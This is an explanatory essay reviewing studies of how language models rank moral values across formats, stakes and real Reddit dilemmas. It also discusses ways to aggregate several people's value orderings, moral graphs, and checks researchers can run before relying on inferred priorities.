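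*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* compares short answers with long ones. Models from five families first chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, with each action linked to a set of values. The researchers used these choices to estimate the strength of each of 301 values with TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates players in team video games. It treats each dilemma as a match between two teams of values. When a model chooses an action, the ratings of the values linked to it rise. Over many dilemmas, the algorithm can separate values that are strong themselves from those that happened to be grouped with strong ones.

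The models then wrote responses of 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with instructions to put their preferred values first. The priorities inferred from the order correlated only weakly with those inferred from the short answers. Priorities from the 5-argument responses also differed from those from the longer responses, while priorities from the 10- and 20-argument responses were more similar to each other.

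The short and long answers differed in how priorities were measured, as well as in length. One measure was based on decisions and the other on the order of arguments, which is a doubtful sign of priority, so the weak correlation may be due to a poor measure. The comparison among the long answers avoids this problem because it uses the same measure throughout. None of the models had more than 10 billion parameters, so larger models from 2026 could be more consistent.

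### Rising stakes and apparent cycles

In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built 3,302 dilemmas that become more serious over five steps. A model might first decide whether to return a lost wallet when it needs the money, and later face someone with a knife who demands the wallet. Nine language models chose between two actions at each step and could see all their earlier choices. Three models, two of them from the nine, labelled each action with one of six moral values, such as care, fairness or loyalty.

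Some priorities held steady as the dilemmas escalated, while others changed. All nine models favoured care throughout. Llama chose authority over liberty in 62% of conflicts between the two at the first step, but in only 33% at the last. Gemini's preference for fairness was almost absent at first but became clear.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models lack stable moral principles and imitate patterns in their training data. The design can't show this, because the later steps raise the stakes and introduce new considerations. A model that always gave each value the same weight would also change its choices if more liberty was at risk in the fifth step than in the first. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to estimate how much of each value was at stake at every step.

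They also report that some models' preferences are non-transitive. Preferences are transitive if someone who puts care above sanctity, and sanctity above fairness, also puts care above fairness. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 are typical:

| Comparison | How often the first value wins |
|---|---|
| Care against sanctity | 59% |
| Sanctity against fairness | 57% |
| Care against fairness | 52% |

These figures fit the order care, then sanctity, then fairness. A cycle would require fairness to beat care more than half the time, but care beats fairness in all three models for which the paper lists figures. The last result is closer to a tie than one might expect, but it does not reverse the order.

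The figures do cause trouble for a model with one fixed weight per value. Under the logistic formula, the log odds of the first two comparisons should add up to those of the third:

1. Care wins 59% of the time against sanctity, which gives log odds of about 0.36.
2. Sanctity wins 57% of the time against fairness, which gives about 0.28.
3. The sum is about 0.65, so care should beat fairness about 66% of the time.

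The observed figure is 52%, so an ordering can be right even when the weights behind it predict badly. Differences in stakes could explain the gap here too, since care conflicts with fairness and with sanctity in different dilemmas.

Differences in stakes can produce a real cycle even when an agent's priorities stay the same. Suppose an agent gives care, fairness and sanctity equal weight and always sides with the value that has more at stake. If more is usually at stake for care when it conflicts with sanctity, for sanctity when it conflicts with fairness, and for fairness when it conflicts with care, the agent will usually choose care over sanctity, sanctity over fairness, and fairness over care. A cycle is therefore a reason to examine the dilemmas before concluding that the agent is irrational.

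### Win rates in everyday dilemmas

Machine-written scenarios may not resemble the choices people bring to an AI system. *Growth First, Care Second?* uses 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit communities, about careers, friendships, and advice for men and for women. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash each chose one of two options. The researchers grouped the values behind the options into four broad ones and calculated how often each value won:

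win rate of a value = average of its win rates against each of the other three

For example, a value that wins 65% of its conflicts with the second value, 60% with the third and 55% with the fourth has a win rate of 60%. Giving each pairing equal weight stops a common conflict from dominating the result.

Benevolence and connection had the lowest win rate in all three models. Exploration and growth clearly beat benevolence and connection, and also beat security and stability. The ranking was fairly steady across communities, though the strength of the preferences varied. Security won more often in the women's advice community than in the careers community, and growth won less often. About 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

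This result doesn't establish that models care more about personal growth than about relationships, because people rarely ask strangers whether to keep a friendship that is going well. If most posts about friendship describe a friend who behaves badly, the option that preserves the friendship offers little, and someone who values friendship highly might still advise leaving. The study doesn't measure how much each option offers or compare the models' choices with those of human advisers. It also assigns one value to each option, so a decision to leave for the sake of both safety and self-respect counts for only one of them.

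### What the models suggest about people

None of these studies shows that people's priorities shift in the same way. Unlike a person, a model won't have to live with the outcome of a dilemma, and its training may have taught it one style for questionnaires and another for advice. It also takes on roles unusually easily. When Zhang and colleagues told models to argue for or against one side of a conflict, the expressed priority moved in the expected direction for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. Human debaters can also argue an assigned side, but they presumably keep their own priorities.

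The studies are more useful as a warning about method. Each one gets different priorities from the same model by changing the format, the stakes or the way of scoring an answer. Researchers who use those methods on people can't assume that the results would agree, and have to test whether they do. The same applies to anyone who uses a language model in place of survey participants, since the priorities in its answers will depend partly on how the questions are asked.

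### Conflicts that nobody asked about

Even if the priorities pass these tests, a system acting for someone will face conflicts that weren't in the data. It can sometimes infer an answer from the conflicts that were. For example, if a person puts privacy above comfort and comfort above tradition, and their values follow a single ordering, then they also put privacy above tradition.

With weights, the system can multiply ratios, but the uncertainty multiplies too. Suppose someone gives privacy 1 to 3 times the weight of comfort, and comfort 2 to 4 times the weight of tradition. Privacy then has 2 to 12 times the weight of tradition, so the system can refuse a proposal that removes one unit of privacy and adds one unit of tradition. If the proposal adds five units of tradition, either accepting or refusing could be right, and the system should ask the person.

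Such a chain can mislead. In the DeepSeek figures above, two measured comparisons gave a prediction of 66% for the third, but the measured result was 52%. Asking directly about the new conflict gives better evidence than a long chain, and this matters more when the decision would be hard to undo. A chain cannot include a value that appears nowhere in the data.

A system also has to act on the priorities it receives, and Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that models can. They instructed two models to treat a single value as their supreme principle, and that value came first in all 20 tests, even when it was power, which one of the models had ranked last. The experiment didn't test whether models can hold several values to a set ratio, such as two to one, which is much harder than following one supreme value.

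### Combining several people's orderings

Systems often serve a group and have to merge its members' priorities. Merging value orderings raises problems beyond the choice, discussed earlier, between utilitarian and egalitarian ways of merging weights. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) illustrates these problems with three experts who have to decide whether to ban diesel cars. The experts rank four values, and the Borda rule gives each value one point for every value an expert ranks below it.

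| | Economic viability | Social fairness | Environmental responsibility | Infrastructure efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Expert 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Expert 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The group ranks economic viability first and social fairness second. The rule uses only rank positions, so an expert who barely distinguishes two values affects the result as much as one who would never trade one for the other.

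It also needs a complete ordering from each person, which verdicts often don't provide. Suppose we had inferred Expert 1's ordering from her verdicts, and they didn't show which of her two lowest values comes last. If we made an arbitrary guess that social fairness comes last instead of environmental responsibility, the totals would become 4 for fairness and 5 for the environment, and the group's second and third values would change places. Lisowski and colleagues prove that no rule that meets a standard set of conditions can always avoid this problem.

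A group could skip the orderings and vote on the attacks directly, keeping an attack if most people consider it effective. This has the advantage that nobody has to reveal their priorities, but the result may make no sense as a set of priorities. Imagine three residents with these orderings:

- Privacy, safety, fairness
- Safety, fairness, privacy
- Fairness, privacy, safety

Suppose a safety argument attacks a privacy argument, a fairness argument attacks the safety argument, and the privacy argument attacks the fairness argument. A different pair of the three residents dismisses each attack, so a majority vote removes all three attacks. To justify this, the group would have to rank privacy above safety, safety above fairness, and fairness above privacy. No single ordering can do that, even though each resident's own ranking is consistent. Lisowski and colleagues also prove a general version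 of this result.

A system that acts on such a vote could not coherently explain its actions in terms of values, and it would have no ordering of values to apply to the next dispute. Aggregating people's orderings would let it do both, but this requires finding out what those orderings are.

### Should observed priorities guide a system?

Even if the priorities are accurate and combined fairly, whether a system should follow them is still an open question. One argument for using the user's priorities is that the system will otherwise follow priorities that come from its developers or its training. *Growth First, Care Second?* raises the concern that models with the same leaning could push many people's decisions in one direction. Using each person's own priorities would reduce that risk.

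The argument against acting on recovered priorities is that people's choices can express habits or pressures that they don't endorse. Someone who regularly gives up sleep for work may want help to stop, but a system that learned from this behaviour to give work a high weight would help them continue. People also hold priorities that harm others. A driver may put a quick journey above the safety of pedestrians, and measuring that priority more accurately gives no reason to act on it.

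Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to address the first of these worries in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* A language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to in a specific situation, such as advising someone who is considering an abortion, rather than how much of one value they would give up for another. It turns each answer into a short description of a value. Participants then judge, for pairs of these values, whether a person who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. Their judgements form a *moral graph*, in which arrows lead from one value to another that people consider wiser in that situation.

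In a trial, 500 Americans used the method on three deliberately divisive questions. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and a similar share considered the resulting graph fair, even if other participants had not judged their value the wisest.

In the town forum example, weights could show that residents give privacy up to twice the weight of politeness, so a large enough improvement in politeness would justify requiring real names. A moral graph might instead show that, when people ask about an illness, residents consider "letting people seek help without fear" wiser than "keeping the conversation orderly". The graph would identify what the forum should protect in that situation, but not how much abuse it should tolerate to do so.

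The case for the moral graph is that it lets people revise their views and learn from others. Someone can judge another person's value to be wiser than their own, which a survey of trade-offs can't record. Klingefjord and colleagues report that values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest even though no one had identified those people as experts. Each arrow in the graph also applies to a particular situation, so the method doesn't assume that one ordering holds everywhere.

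Weights are more useful than a moral graph when amounts matter. A system can use them to judge when a small loss of an important value is worth a large gain in another, and a researcher can test them against choices the person hasn't made yet. It is less clear what evidence would show that a moral graph is wrong. Participants' belief that a process is fair doesn't show that its winning values are wise, and their judgements may depend on how the language model worded each value. The graph's arrows could also form a cycle, as majority votes can.

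The two methods could work together. A moral graph could help decide which values a system should consider in a situation, and weights could determine how much of one value to give up for another. Someone would still have to decide what to do when the two methods give conflicting results, for example when most people judge a value wiser but seldom give up anything for it.

### Checks before relying on an ordering

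A researcher who has inferred people's priorities can test them with a few additions to the survey:

1. **Predict conflicts held back from the analysis.** Set aside some of each person's answers, including a few pairs of values that the remaining answers never compare. Report how much better the priorities predict these answers than a guess that gives everyone the most common one.
2. **Ask for the person's own ranking.** Have people compare the values directly, two at a time, instead of rating each one alone. Then show them the inferred ordering and ask what is wrong with it. Outside judges are a weak substitute, as the evaluators in the Dutch survey showed when they agreed on less than half of their definite judgements.
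3. **Reframe the case.** Present the same conflict with the opposite conclusion, and give a comparison group the same version twice. Only changes beyond those in the comparison group count as framing effects.
4. **Vary the stakes.** Change one effect at a time until the person switches sides, then repeat the exercise in another context. Stable weights should produce a switch at about the same ratio. If someone never switches, report the limit reached and not a weight.
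5. **Include a verdict that every ordering shares.** If people reject an argument that all orderings accept, ask them why before inferring anything from their other verdicts.
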